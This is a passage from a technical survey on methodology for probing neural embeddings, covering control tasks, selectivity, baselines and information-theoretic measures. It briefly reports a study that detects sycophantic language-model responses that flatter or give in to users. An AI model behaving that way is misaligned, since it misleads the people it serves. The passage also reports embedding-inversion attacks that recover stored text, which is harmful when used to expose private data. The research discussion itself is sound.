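With two equally common labels, the control should score about 50%, and the formula becomes $S = 2a - 1$. The best English and Russian probes are 97.3% accurate, which gives 0.95, and the best Finnish probe is 94.5% accurate, which gives 0.89. Both match the selectivities in the paper, and the Indonesian and Korean values fit too, so in these five languages selectivity is just accuracy on a different scale. A selectivity above 0.5 here only means that accuracy is above 75%, though Kokot and Poelman treat it as a sign that a model uses genuine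 linguistic patterns.

For Arabic and Japanese, the control score can be calculated as $c = a/(1+S)$. The Arabic probe has an accuracy $a$ of 85.7% and a selectivity $S$ of 0.20, so its control must have scored 71.4%. Always guessing the more common type in the unbalanced Arabic test set gives the same score. The low selectivity therefore comes partly from the test set's imbalance and is not evidence that the probe memorised anything.

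The Japanese probe has an accuracy of 82.6% and a selectivity of 1.07, which is higher than a perfect probe could reach against a 50% control. The selectivity is this high because the control's accuracy was only 39.8%. Chance may explain part of that low accuracy, since the Japanese accuracies are all consistent with a test set of 92 questions, and a score on so few questions can easily be off by five points. With a 50% control, the Japanese selectivity would be 0.65, and Japanese would fall from first place to fourth.

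Noise in the control can reverse a ranking. On the Arabic questions, logistic regression on word-piece frequencies is 90.9% accurate and boosted decision trees are 97.4% accurate. The regression still has the higher selectivity (0.92 against 0.83), but only because its control happened to score 47.2% and the trees' control 53.2%.

With larger datasets, the noise disappears and the control score is practically constant. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 language models classified the state of the evidence available to the model into three classes. Accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 with the real labels, but only from 0.326 to 0.341 with shuffled ones, so subtracting the control lowers every model's score by about 0.33. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels, citing Hewitt and Liang for the method. Its average control scores stay within a quarter of a point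 of the baseline on all three tasks.

For regression, Kokot and Poelman use the corresponding formula for mean squared error:

$$S = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{control}} - \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{real}}}{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{control}}} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{real}}}{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{control}}}$$

When the labels are random, the best a probe can do is to predict their mean, in which case $S$ equals $R^2$. A real control probe usually fits some noise and does worse than that. If its error is $k$ times that of the mean predictor, then

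$$S = 1 - \frac{1-R^2}{k}$$

so a worse control makes the probe look better. The table shows three languages on the combined complexity score.

| | Probe error | Control error | Mean predictor | Selectivity | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.016 | 0.073 | 0.063 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Russian | 0.039 | 0.069 | 0.059 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Korean | 0.043 | 0.093 | 0.036 | 0.53 | −0.19 |

The Korean probe does worse than always predicting the mean, yet it has higher selectivity than the Russian probe, which clearly beats the mean. Kokot and Poelman list layer 3 as the best layer for Korean and layer 2 as the weakest, although the probe on layer 2 has the lower error, 0.041. They apparently ranked the layers by selectivity, and layer 3 came first because its control had such a high error.

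### What shuffled labels can reveal

A shuffled-label control is still worth running because it should score at chance, so a score clearly above chance means something is wrong with the experiment. One common cause is choosing the best layer on the test data. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a language model's answers to medical questions were correct. With shuffled labels, the AUC averaged 0.488 over all layers, close to the expected 0.5, but the best layer reached 0.622 for one model. The real labels gave 0.710 to 0.770, so layer selection doesn't explain the whole result, but 0.5 is too low a baseline for a best-layer score.

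*Excess Separability* (2026), which tests whether a model has seen a benchmark during training, repeats the selection in every shuffle. For each layer it subtracts the accuracy of a classifier that uses only nuisance features from the probe's accuracy, and it keeps the largest difference. It then compares the real maximum with the maxima from the shuffled labels. With $B$ shuffles, the usual p-value is

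$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles that match or beat the real result}}{B + 1}$$

With only 20 shuffles, the number used in *Learning to Read Out* (2026), $p$ can't fall below 1/21, or about 0.048.

The spread of the shuffled scores matters most in small datasets. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) applies the test to embeddings of brain recordings. A probe trained to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia scored 0.670, while probes with shuffled labels averaged 0.517 with a standard deviation of 0.106. With that much spread, the difference was not significant at the 0.05 level ($p = 0.099$).

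Shuffling labels can also expose duplicated sentences if all copies of a sentence get the same random label. Suppose 10% of the test sentences also occur in the training data. On a two-label task, a probe that memorises can then reach $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 55\%$. If each copy gets its own random label, the score stays at 50% and the shuffle doesn't reveal the duplicates.

Ordinary shuffling cannot detect a surface cue. It breaks the link between the label and every feature of the sentence, so a probe that relies on the word "yesterday" falls to chance just like one that relies on tense. The drop in the medical study therefore doesn't justify its conclusion that the probe uses the correctness signal and not spurious structure. The EEG study is more careful, concluding only that a score depends on the labels and noting that leakage or confounding could still be responsible.

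Shuffling labels within matched groups is more informative. *Learning to Read Out* probes the vectors of single tokens for categories of meaning and shuffles labels only among tokens of similar frequency, length and other surface features. A probe that relies on frequency then keeps its advantage over guessing, so the control score shows how well a probe can do using frequency alone.

### Cover's count

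Test accuracy on shuffled labels doesn't measure memorisation, but training accuracy does. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many ways of dividing $n$ points into two classes a linear classifier can reproduce without a single error. If the classifier has $N$ free weights and the points have no special alignment, the number is

$$C(n,N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

out of $2^n$ possible labellings. Up to $n = N$, the classifier can fit all of them. At $n = 2N$, the sum covers exactly half of the binomial coefficients, so the classifier can fit exactly half of the labellings.

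A linear probe on a 768-dimensional embedding has 769 free weights, including the bias, so it can fit half of all possible labellings of 1,538 sentences. That share drops sharply around that number, from more than 99.9% at 1,400 sentences to less than one in 10,000 at 1,700.

Kokot and Poelman trained on 70% of each language's questions, or about 640 to 960. Even a linear probe could have fitted almost any labelling of that many questions, and their probes also had a hidden layer. A perfect score on the training questions would therefore not be evidence that the embeddings encode the property being probed. Conneau and colleagues' suite has 100,000 training sentences per task, and a linear probe of this size could not come close to memorising random labels for that many.

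Cover's result describes what a probe could fit, but weight penalties and early stopping can prevent it from memorising the labels. Training the probe on shuffled labels and reporting its accuracy on the training sentences shows directly how much it memorises. This requires no extra training if the shuffled-label control is already being run.

### Random labels for something that recurs

A control task for sentences requires an element that occurs in many of them. Each value of the element gets a random label, and every sentence takes the label of its value. The choice of element determines which shortcut the task tests for.

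| Element with random labels | What a high control score shows |
|---|---|
| Main verb | The probe can identify the verb and memorise a label for it |
| Template or construction | The probe can recognise the form of the sentence |
| Topic | The probe can recognise what the sentence is about |
| Author | The probe can recognise who wrote it |

A memorised label helps the probe only if the labelled element occurs in both the training and the test sentences, so the choice of element depends on the split. Random labels for main verbs would be useless in Conneau and colleagues' tense task, because no main verb occurs on both sides of the split. For Tam's probe, which predicts party from tweets by members of Congress, the obvious choice would be to label authors, assigning every politician a random party and retraining the probe. A high control score would mean that the probe can recognise individual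 politicians, so its success with the real parties might not depend on partisan language.

As with words, a high control score doesn't prove that the probe used the shortcut on the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks remove the ambiguity of natural language. Sentence-level controls have the same weakness because they give all sentences from a template the same random label, even though those sentences can have different labels in the real task.

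*Probing for Understanding of English Verb Classes and Alternations* (Yi, Bruno and colleagues, 2022) used a control of this kind that could not work. The paper tested whether BERT's vectors encode which verbs fit which sentence patterns. For example, "spray" fits the pattern in "Jack sprayed the wall with paint", but "pour" doesn't, so "Tamara poured the bowl with water" is ungrammatical. The control gave each verb a random label. A linear probe scored 98.5% on the real task with a selectivity of 42.0 points, which implies 56.5% accuracy on the control.

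But each verb had only one vector, and cross-validation put different verbs in the training and test data, so no random label could carry over. In the real data, 101 of 343 verbs fit the pattern. If a probe answers yes and no in those proportions, without any relation to the labels, it is right with a probability of

$$0.294^2 + 0.706^2 = 0.585$$

which is close to the reported control score. Always answering no would have scored about 70.6%. Yi and colleagues prefer the linear probe because it is more selective than one with a hidden layer, but the difference of 2.3 points is about eight verbs and could easily be chance.

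They also probed averaged sentence embeddings for grammaticality, without a control task. A control could work if the same verbs occur in training and test sentences. Since grammaticality depends on the verb and the pattern together, each combination should get its own random label.

*Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) includes a task about the smallest phrase that contains two given words. The control for this task assigns a random label to each pair of word types. There are many more pairs than words, so this control is harder than one based on single words. A low control score may then mean only that few pairs recur.

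*Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) groups items by scenario and labels how each piece of evidence bears on a question, using labels such as "favors" and "challenges". Each of its 1,000 shuffles exchanges the labels in the same way for all items in a scenario, but the exchange varies between scenarios. In one scenario, for instance, every "favors" might become "challenges". This preserves the relationships between items in a scenario. Shuffling the labels one by one would treat the items as independent, which can make a weak result look significant.

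Other studies are less clear about what recurs between the training and test sets. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* ran control tasks with random labels for all five of its tasks and took the low scores as evidence of high selectivity. One task has 1,120 sentence pairs for training and 280 for testing. If each pair had its own random label, the control score would have been low whatever the probe's selectivity.

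In *Probing Multimodal Embeddings for Linguistic Properties* (2021), Dahlgren Lindström, Bensch and colleagues recommend control tasks for embeddings of captioned images but don't report any. One of their results still works as a control. They replaced the main word in about half of the captions and trained a probe to detect the change. The image alone can't show whether they altered its caption, yet a probe with a hidden layer scored 53.3% from one model's image embeddings, where guessing gives 50.2%. With 5,000 test pairs, this difference is unlikely to be chance. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues suspect that the probe learned something other than the intended task. Perhaps their program could alter captions more easily for some kinds of image than for others, which would link the label to the image's content.

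### Untrained encoders

Another control keeps the task but uses an encoder with random weights. Conneau and colleagues did this for each of their architectures. The table compares their max-pooling LSTM without training and after training to translate into French. The probe had a hidden layer. All figures are percentages.

| | Untrained | Translation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word content | 88.8 | 58.3 | −30.5 |
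| Odd man out | 73.3 | 73.2 | −0.1 |
| Tense | 89.2 | 89.5 | 0.3 |
| Bigram shift | 70.6 | 73.7 | 3.1 |
| Subject number | 85.8 | 90.3 | 4.5 |
| Tree depth | 46.2 | 51.7 | 5.5 |
| Length | 73.3 | 80.1 | 6.8 |
| Coordination inversion | 68.3 | 75.4 | 7.1 |
| Object number | 81.9 | 89.1 | 7.2 |
| Top constituents | 71.8 | 81.9 | 10.1 |

On most tasks, the trained encoder's score alone overstates the effect of training. On bigram shift, the trained encoder scores 73.7% and one with random weights scores 70.6%, so the trained score is weak evidence that training taught the encoder English word order. Even an untrained LSTM's output depends on the order of its inputs, and the probe can learn to tell normal word order from swapped words using 100,000 examples.

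On the odd man out task, six of the seven trained versions of this LSTM score between 73.2% and 73.6%, about the same as the untrained one, although their training tasks have little in common. The LSTM that outputs its last state scores 51.1% untrained and at most 55.6% after training, so the architecture matters far more than the training here. Conneau and colleagues note that information about word positions shouldn't help, because the replaced word can be anywhere in the sentence. They suspect that some other bias of the architecture explains the high scores.

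They also compared the untrained encoder with people on the same sentences. Its probe labeled 83% of the sentences as altered, when only 52% were, so it must have mislabeled at least 31 of every 48 intact sentences, or about 65%. With that error rate, the probe was hardly responding to plausibility. The probes on the trained encoders may well rely on the same unknown cue, so their scores are weak evidence that training taught the encoders to detect odd words.

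These encoders have an untrained LSTM but take pretrained fastText word vectors as input, so comparing them with trained encoders shows what training the LSTM adds. Randomising the word vectors as well gives a weaker baseline and a larger difference, so a study should specify which parts are random.

A trained encoder can also score below an untrained one. The translation encoder does much worse on word content because training either changed how it stores words or made it discard some of them.

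*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for comparing a trained model with randomly reinitialised copies instead of with random guessing. It does this for BERT on sentiment and part-of-speech tagging. Much of the part-of-speech information is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers, so a comparison with guessing would attribute all of it to the model's computation. The difference from the random copies measures what the trained layers add.

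### Word counts

Another control is to train a classifier on the text itself, without the encoder. The usual features are TF-IDF weights, which count how often each word occurs in a text and reduce the weight of words that occur in most texts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which probes for unsafe prompts, trains the same kind of classifier on text features as on activations. It tested single words, adjacent word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and the number of characters alone, and used the best of the four, character sequences, as its baseline.

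In Kokot and Poelman's Arabic data, this baseline, boosted trees on word-piece frequencies, identifies the question type with 97.4% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for the best probe. Arabic marks yes-or-no questions with a particle, *hal*, so a classifier can mostly rely on that word. Fine-tuning the whole encoder reached only 74.1%, although the encoder receives the particle as input. The poor results are therefore probably due more to training on fewer than 800 Arabic examples than to a lack of information in the embeddings.

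The best probe beats the word-piece classifiers in the other six languages, by 18.5 points in Japanese but only 2.8 in Korean. The reported accuracies suggest that the Korean test set has 110 questions, so a 2.8-point gap would be three questions.

Word counts are a rather weak baseline for sentence embeddings, and averaged word vectors are a stricter one. On Conneau and colleagues' tense task, a classifier using single-word TF-IDF scores 77.7%, while averaged word vectors score 89.1%. On subject number, the scores are 68.9% and 82.1%. Both methods ignore word order, but the averages do better because word vectors already group past-tense verbs together, while a word-count classifier has to learn every verb from the labelled examples. An encoder can therefore beat word counts by more than ten points without representing word order.

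The number of labelled examples matters for the same reason. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier trained on word counts detects toxic text with an AUC of 0.836 when given 500 labelled examples and 0.904 when given about 5,000. On sentiment it reaches 0.83, well below the 0.97 of a method based on activations, presumably because it misclassifies phrases like "not bad".

Studies of language-model activations now often include such a baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both always predicting the most common label and a classifier trained on the question's text. It reports the probe's margin over the stronger of these two baselines.

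A probe's lead over word counts is sometimes small. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to detect responses that flatter the user or give in to them. Word counts came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUC of the probes for Gemma 3 12B and within 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama result shows only that information about sycophancy is easier to extract from the activations than from word counts. The paper takes it to mean that the activations contain information beyond what is in the text, but the model computes its activations from the text.

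*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) classified the steps in language models' written reasoning. Probes did better than word counts overall, but word counts were slightly better at recognising steps that break a problem into parts, because models use stock phrases for these.

The baseline should get the same text as the model. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed models that decide whether to intervene or stay silent. Before the model reasoned, the probes did only modestly better than a classifier trained on the input text alone, but after it reasoned they did substantially better. The paper concludes that reasoning adds information about the decision that the prompt alone doesn't reveal. That seems right, but the reasoning may state the decision in plain words. Testing whether the activations offer anything more would require a classifier trained on the reasoning as well as the prompt.

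### Removing the easy test items

A baseline shows how many test items a shortcut can solve. Researchers can then remove those items and compare encoders on the rest. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) did this for 17 datasets. In edge probing, the probe receives the vector of a word or phrase, or the average of two such vectors, and predicts a label such as a part of speech or a grammatical relation.

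Many test items also occur in the training data with only one label, so a probe can label them correctly by memorising. These items make up 97% of the test set in the Penn Treebank tagging data, but only 3% in a dataset of relations between nouns. Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed them and compared BERT with a randomly initialised copy. The table gives accuracies for linear probes. The accuracies for all items are calculated from the filtered accuracies and relative drops reported in their paper.

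| | BERT, all items | Random, all items | BERT, filtered | Random, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, English Web Treebank | 94.4 | 63.5 | 79.7 | 25.9 |
| Named entities, CoNLL 2003 | 96.8 | 82.8 | 88.0 | 54.3 |
| Chunking, CoNLL 2000 | 92.6 | 67.5 | 81.4 | 50.3 |
| Dependency prediction, Penn Treebank | 68.9 | 66.3 | 64.5 | 63.1 |

The gap between the encoders grows sharply on the first three tasks, from 31 to 54 points in tagging. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that memorisable test items largely explain why random encoders seemed almost as good as trained ones in earlier work.

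The filtered comparison is somewhat unfair to an entirely random encoder. Such an encoder assigns an arbitrary vector to a word that is missing from the probe's training data, which gives the probe almost no information about that word. BERT's token vectors would help with the same word even if its layers added nothing. A fairer baseline would combine BERT's trained token vectors with random layers.

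Filtering also made no difference to dependency prediction, where the probe classifies whether two words are grammatically linked. The linear probe does badly with both encoders, probably because it receives only the average of the two vectors. When the probe has a hidden layer, BERT scores 86.7% on the filtered items and the random copy scores 80.1%.

Whole sentences rarely repeat, so for sentence embeddings one has to filter test items by a shortcut other than repetition. In Conneau and colleagues' tense task, one such shortcut is to guess the majority tense of the sentence's verbs, which matches the tense of the main verb in 95.2% of the 10,000 test sentences. The other 480 or so test whether an embedding identifies the main verb. Averaged word vectors should do badly on these sentences, unlike an encoder that represents the main clause. A score on 480 sentences is uncertain by about four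 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to detect a large difference.

Researchers can also write such items deliberately. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed language models for the capabilities that a user's request requires, and included 220 requests whose wording points to the wrong answer. On the property that the wording was meant to disguise, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were 79.1% accurate, compared with about 62% for classifiers that used word sequences or E5 sentence embeddings. This gap is better evidence than a lead on ordinary requests, where the wording usually points to the right answer.

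## Measuring the probe's effort: information, description length and training size

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* treats probing as estimating how much information an embedding contains about a property. It concludes that the best probe for this purpose is the most accurate one, however complex it is. It therefore rejects the concern that motivates control tasks, which is that a probe can learn too much by itself.

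### The argument from mutual information

Let $z$ be the property, $x$ the sentence and $h = f(x)$ its embedding. The entropy $H(z)$ is the average uncertainty about the label, in bits, and $H(z\mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the embedding. Mutual information is the difference:

$$I(z;h) = H(z) - H(z\mid h)$$

Nobody can compute $H(z\mid h)$ exactly, but the average loss of a probe $g$ gives an upper bound on it. If $p$ is the true distribution of labels given the embedding, the loss in bits is

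$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 g(z\mid h)\big] = H(z\mid h) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,g)\big]$$

The last term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. For English part-of-speech tags, $H(z)$ is 3.61 bits, and the chosen probe on multilingual BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits. The vectors therefore contain at least 3.38 bits about the tag. A less accurate probe would only have given a looser bound, so on this view higher selectivity is no reason to prefer one.

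The argument then turns against probing itself. By the data-processing inequality, no computation on a sentence can add information about its properties:

$$I(z;x) \ge I(z;f(x))$$

If different sentences always get different embeddings, $f$ has an inverse on those embeddings, and applying the inequality a second time gives

$$I(z;f(x)) \ge I\big(z;f^{-1}(f(x))\big) = I(z;x)$$

so the two quantities are equal. Suppose, for example, that the sentence determines its tense and both tenses are equally common. Every invertible encoder then contains exactly one bit about tense, even an untrained one. Measured by mutual information, all such encoders tie, and the result describes the language rather than the encoder.

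### Control functions

The paper proposes control functions in place of control tasks. A control function $c$ transforms the embedding in a way that may discard information, and the gain is the amount discarded:

$$G = I(z;h) - I(z;c(h)) = H(z\mid c(h)) - H(z\mid h)$$

The experiments used functions that remove context by mapping BERT's vector for a word in a sentence back to the word, then looking up a fixed vector for that word. In practice, the experiments trained one probe on BERT's vectors and another on the fixed vectors, then took the difference between their losses.

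With fastText as the fixed vectors, the estimated gain for part-of-speech tags was positive in only five of eleven languages. It was 0.16 bits in English and 0.27 in Korean, but −0.13 in Turkish. For dependency labels, which depend more on context, the gain was positive in all eleven languages and largest in English, at 0.55 bits.

A true gain can't be negative, so the Turkish figure must be an estimation error. The paper attributes such errors to limited training data. Its second control, which gave each word an arbitrary vector with no prior information about the word's use, shows how much this matters. As long as no two words share a fastText vector, both kinds of vector identify the word, so they have the same mutual information with the tag. Yet in Basque the loss was 0.29 bits with fastText and 0.80 with the arbitrary vectors. The probe evidently learned the tags much more easily from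 fastText, probably most of all for words that were rare or missing in the training data. So even with deep probes chosen from 50 candidates, the experiment measured ease of extraction as well as information.

The paper itself accepts ease of extraction as a legitimate goal and calls for a rigorous definition of the term. Its objection to control tasks may also matter less in practice than it seems. Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz later found the two kinds of control almost equivalent in theory and in experiments.

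### Can embeddings be inverted?

The premise that different sentences get different embeddings is false for averages of fixed word vectors, which ignore word order, but much more plausible for transformers. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved a version of it for language models that process text from left to right.

In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their last-token vectors as a function of the model's weights. In a transformer with smooth activation functions, this function is real-analytic, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance isn't zero. Randomly drawn starting weights therefore give the two prompts different vectors with probability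 one, and gradient descent preserves this over any finite number of steps. They also found no identical vectors in billions of comparisons on six language models.

The theorem does not cover encoders that read in both directions, such as BERT, or the averaging of token vectors. It also assumes exact real numbers. A 768-dimensional vector of 32-bit numbers has 24,576 bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries up to 15.6 bits, so some token sequences longer than about 1,575 tokens must share a vector. This limit is not a problem for single sentences, but it drops to about 49 tokens if a database stores only one bit per coordinate.

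Giving each text a different vector also doesn't guarantee that anyone can recover the text. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm recovers a prompt exactly, but it needs the vectors at every position in a layer. It tries candidate tokens for the first position until one produces the observed vector, then moves on to the second. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover the text efficiently from the final vector alone. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses a more practical criterion, under which a model is invertible if someone can find a function that inverts it.

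Commercial text embeddings are partly invertible by that criterion. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained one network to guess a text from its embedding and another to correct the guess by comparing its embedding with the target. For texts of 60 to 80 characters embedded with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the method recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. With Mistral's model, it recovered 31.6% and 18.5%. An earlier version of the attack had recovered 92% of 32-token texts in its best setting. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) still recovered part of the text from embeddings with added random noise.

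These results support the premise fairly well for short texts, and a failed inversion, like a failed probe, doesn't prove that the information is missing. They also show that the premise implies little about usefulness. Elaasar and Lopes trained two networks of 220 million parameters each, which took about 61 hours on five GPUs for OpenAI's embeddings. A linear probe for tense on a 768-dimensional embedding has 769 parameters. Both extract information from an embedding, but only the linear probe's success would suggest that tense is easy to find there.

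### Usable information

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) make this reply in *Conditional probing* with an example from encryption. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version, because mutual information puts no limit on the computation used to recover the topic, including breaking the code. The readable version is more useful because someone has already decrypted it. An encoder can likewise make the information in a sentence easier to use without adding any.

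Their alternative limits the probe to a chosen family of functions $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest expected loss that any probe in the family can reach, and usable information is the resulting reduction:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(z\mid h) = \inf_{g\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 g(z\mid h)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(h\to z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(z\mid h)$$

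If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information, and all invertible encoders again score the same. With a smaller family, their scores can differ, and an encoder can increase usable information by changing how its input is represented.

Hewitt and colleagues also changed how probes use a baseline. Suppose that 90% of words have only one possible part of speech, and that an embedding contains the tags of the other 10% and nothing else. Alone, it does far worse than a fixed word vector, so subtracting the baseline's score makes it look useless, although it supplies exactly what the word vector lacks. Conditional probing gives the baseline $b$ to both probes:

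$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h\to z\mid b) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(z\mid b) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(z\mid b,h)$$

One probe receives $b$ joined to $h$, and the other receives $b$ joined to a vector of zeros.

They applied this to ELMo with linear probes, using ELMo's own input word vectors as the baseline. For detailed part-of-speech tags, ordinary subtraction put the first LSTM layer 0.20 bits above the baseline and the second layer 0.16 bits above it. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.21 and 0.20, so most of the second layer's apparent loss was of information already in the word vectors. In RoBERTa, too, part-of-speech information missing from the input layer remained accessible in much deeper layers than ordinary subtraction indicated.

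The remaining difference of 0.01 bits between the ELMo layers is too small to interpret. In theory, a conditional score can't be lower than the subtracted one, because the joint probe can ignore $b$. But for sentiment, the first layer scored 0.17 conditionally and 0.18 by subtraction, so the estimates can be off by at least 0.01 bits.

Sentiment was the only whole-sentence property in the study, but the method suits sentence embeddings well. In Conneau and colleagues' tense task, for example, averaged word vectors and the translation encoder scored almost the same. The two probes might fail on the same sentences or on quite different ones, and a probe that receives both embeddings would show which.

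### Description length

Usable information does not reflect how many examples the probe needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, account for this effort by using the probe to compress the labels. A sender has the embeddings and the labels, and wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the embeddings. If both have the same probe, sending a label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the probe gives that label.

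The receiver doesn't have the trained probe, however. In the online code, the two agree beforehand on the probe's design, its random seed and how to train it. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the last block, which ends at $t_S = n$. The total is

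$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 g_i(z_j\mid h_j)$$

where $g_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels.

Here is an example with 80 sentences, two possible labels and two encoders. For simplicity, each probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

| Labels sent | Labels used for training | Encoder A, probability | Bits | Encoder B, probability | Bits |
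|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 11–20 | 10 | 0.71 | 5 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 21–40 | 20 | 0.84 | 5 | 0.71 | 10 |
| 41–80 | 40 | 0.92 | 5 | 0.92 | 5 |
| Total | | | 25 | | 35 |

Encoding the labels without a probe would take 80 bits. After 40 training labels the two probes are equally good, so a study that trained on 40 sentences would find no difference between the encoders. Encoder A has the shorter code because its probe learned the pattern from fewer labels.

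Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which charges for the probe's weights directly. It replaces each weight with a probability distribution, and weights that need little precision cost few bits. With $\alpha$ for the distribution over weights agreed on beforehand and $\beta$ for the one after training, the length is

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log_2 g_\theta(z_j\mid h_j)$$

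They tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives accuracy in percent and the length of the online code in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Code, real | Code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
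| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the input vectors, the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real tags, but the random labels need a much longer code. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs, and the random labels needed a longer code in all ten but had higher accuracy in only eight. The variational code also pruned the probe during training. When probing the model's first layer, it kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's hidden layers for real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for random labels.

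Part of this contrast would appear with any embedding. The receiver can't know a word's random label until the sender has transmitted it in some form. With 40,000 word types and about four bits per label, that takes at least about 160,000 bits. Real tags follow patterns that hold across words, so they have no such minimum. A longer code for the control task therefore confirms that the measure accounts for memorising, but it provides little information about ELMo.

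Comparisons between encoders are more informative. Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's trained LSTM layers with random ones and kept its input vectors. On part-of-speech tags from another corpus, the probe's accuracy on the first layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the online code length grew from 192,000 to 294,000 bits. For phrase labelling, the code length grew from 570,000 to 1,081,000 bits.

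The two codes give less consistent results than Voita and Titov suggest. On coreference, where the probe decides whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the trained network's second layer has a shorter online code than the random network's (55,000 bits against 65,000) but a longer variational code (56,800 against 54,300). The codes also rank the trained layers differently for named entities.

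Ray Choudhury and Kalra doubt that the extra machinery is necessary, since ordinary probes separated trained from random encoders once they had removed the test items that a probe could memorise. They add a theoretical objection. For simple models and large datasets, a standard approximation puts the cost of a model with $m$ parameters at

$$\frac{m}{2}\log_2 n$$

bits, which doesn't depend on the embeddings. A linear probe with 769 parameters and 100,000 examples would cost about 6,400 bits for any encoder, so a comparison of code lengths would reduce to a comparison of losses. This is a good argument for linear probes on large datasets. It doesn't apply to the ELMo tagging experiment, where the probe started with about two million weights and had only 950,000 training labels.

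### Accuracy against complexity

A single code length fixes how much accuracy counts against complexity. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pareto Probing* that, in the variational code, this balance depends on the agreed distribution over weights, which a researcher could choose to favour certain probes. They prefer to show the whole trade-off as a frontier of Pareto optimal probes. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate.

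To summarise a frontier, they use its hypervolume. If both scales run from 0 to 1 and $a(c)$ is the best accuracy of any probe with complexity up to $c$, the hypervolume is the area

$$\int_0^1 a(c)\,dc$$

For example, suppose one probe of an embedding has complexity 0.2 and accuracy 0.8, and another has complexity 0.6 and accuracy 0.9. The area is $0.4\times0.8 + 0.4\times0.9 = 0.68$.

Pimentel and colleagues measured a probe's complexity in several ways. For linear probes, one measure was the nuclear norm of the weight matrix $W$ (the sum of its singular values), which they limited by adding $\lambda\|W\|_*$ to the loss. For probes with hidden layers, they trained the probe on shuffled labels and measured its accuracy on the training examples.

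With probe complexity measured by the nuclear norm, fastText vectors and vectors that only identify the word both beat BERT at part-of-speech tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, at every level of complexity. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the task is too easy. Looking up each word's tag in the training data is 83% to 87% accurate in those languages.

Their word-identity vectors had an unfair advantage, though, because they were the only vectors that training could adjust. Training could encode the tags in these vectors, which the nuclear norm of $W$ doesn't measure. The norm also depends on scale, since doubling every embedding lets a probe make the same predictions with weights half as large. It is therefore unsuitable for comparing encoders unless their vectors are on a common scale.

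The results were more sensible on a harder task, in which the probe had to find the head of every word in a sentence. With complexity measured as accuracy on shuffled training labels, the English hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText, which was barely above the 0.39 for random word vectors. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi it scored 0.25 against 0.27 for fastText.

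### Which family of probes to choose

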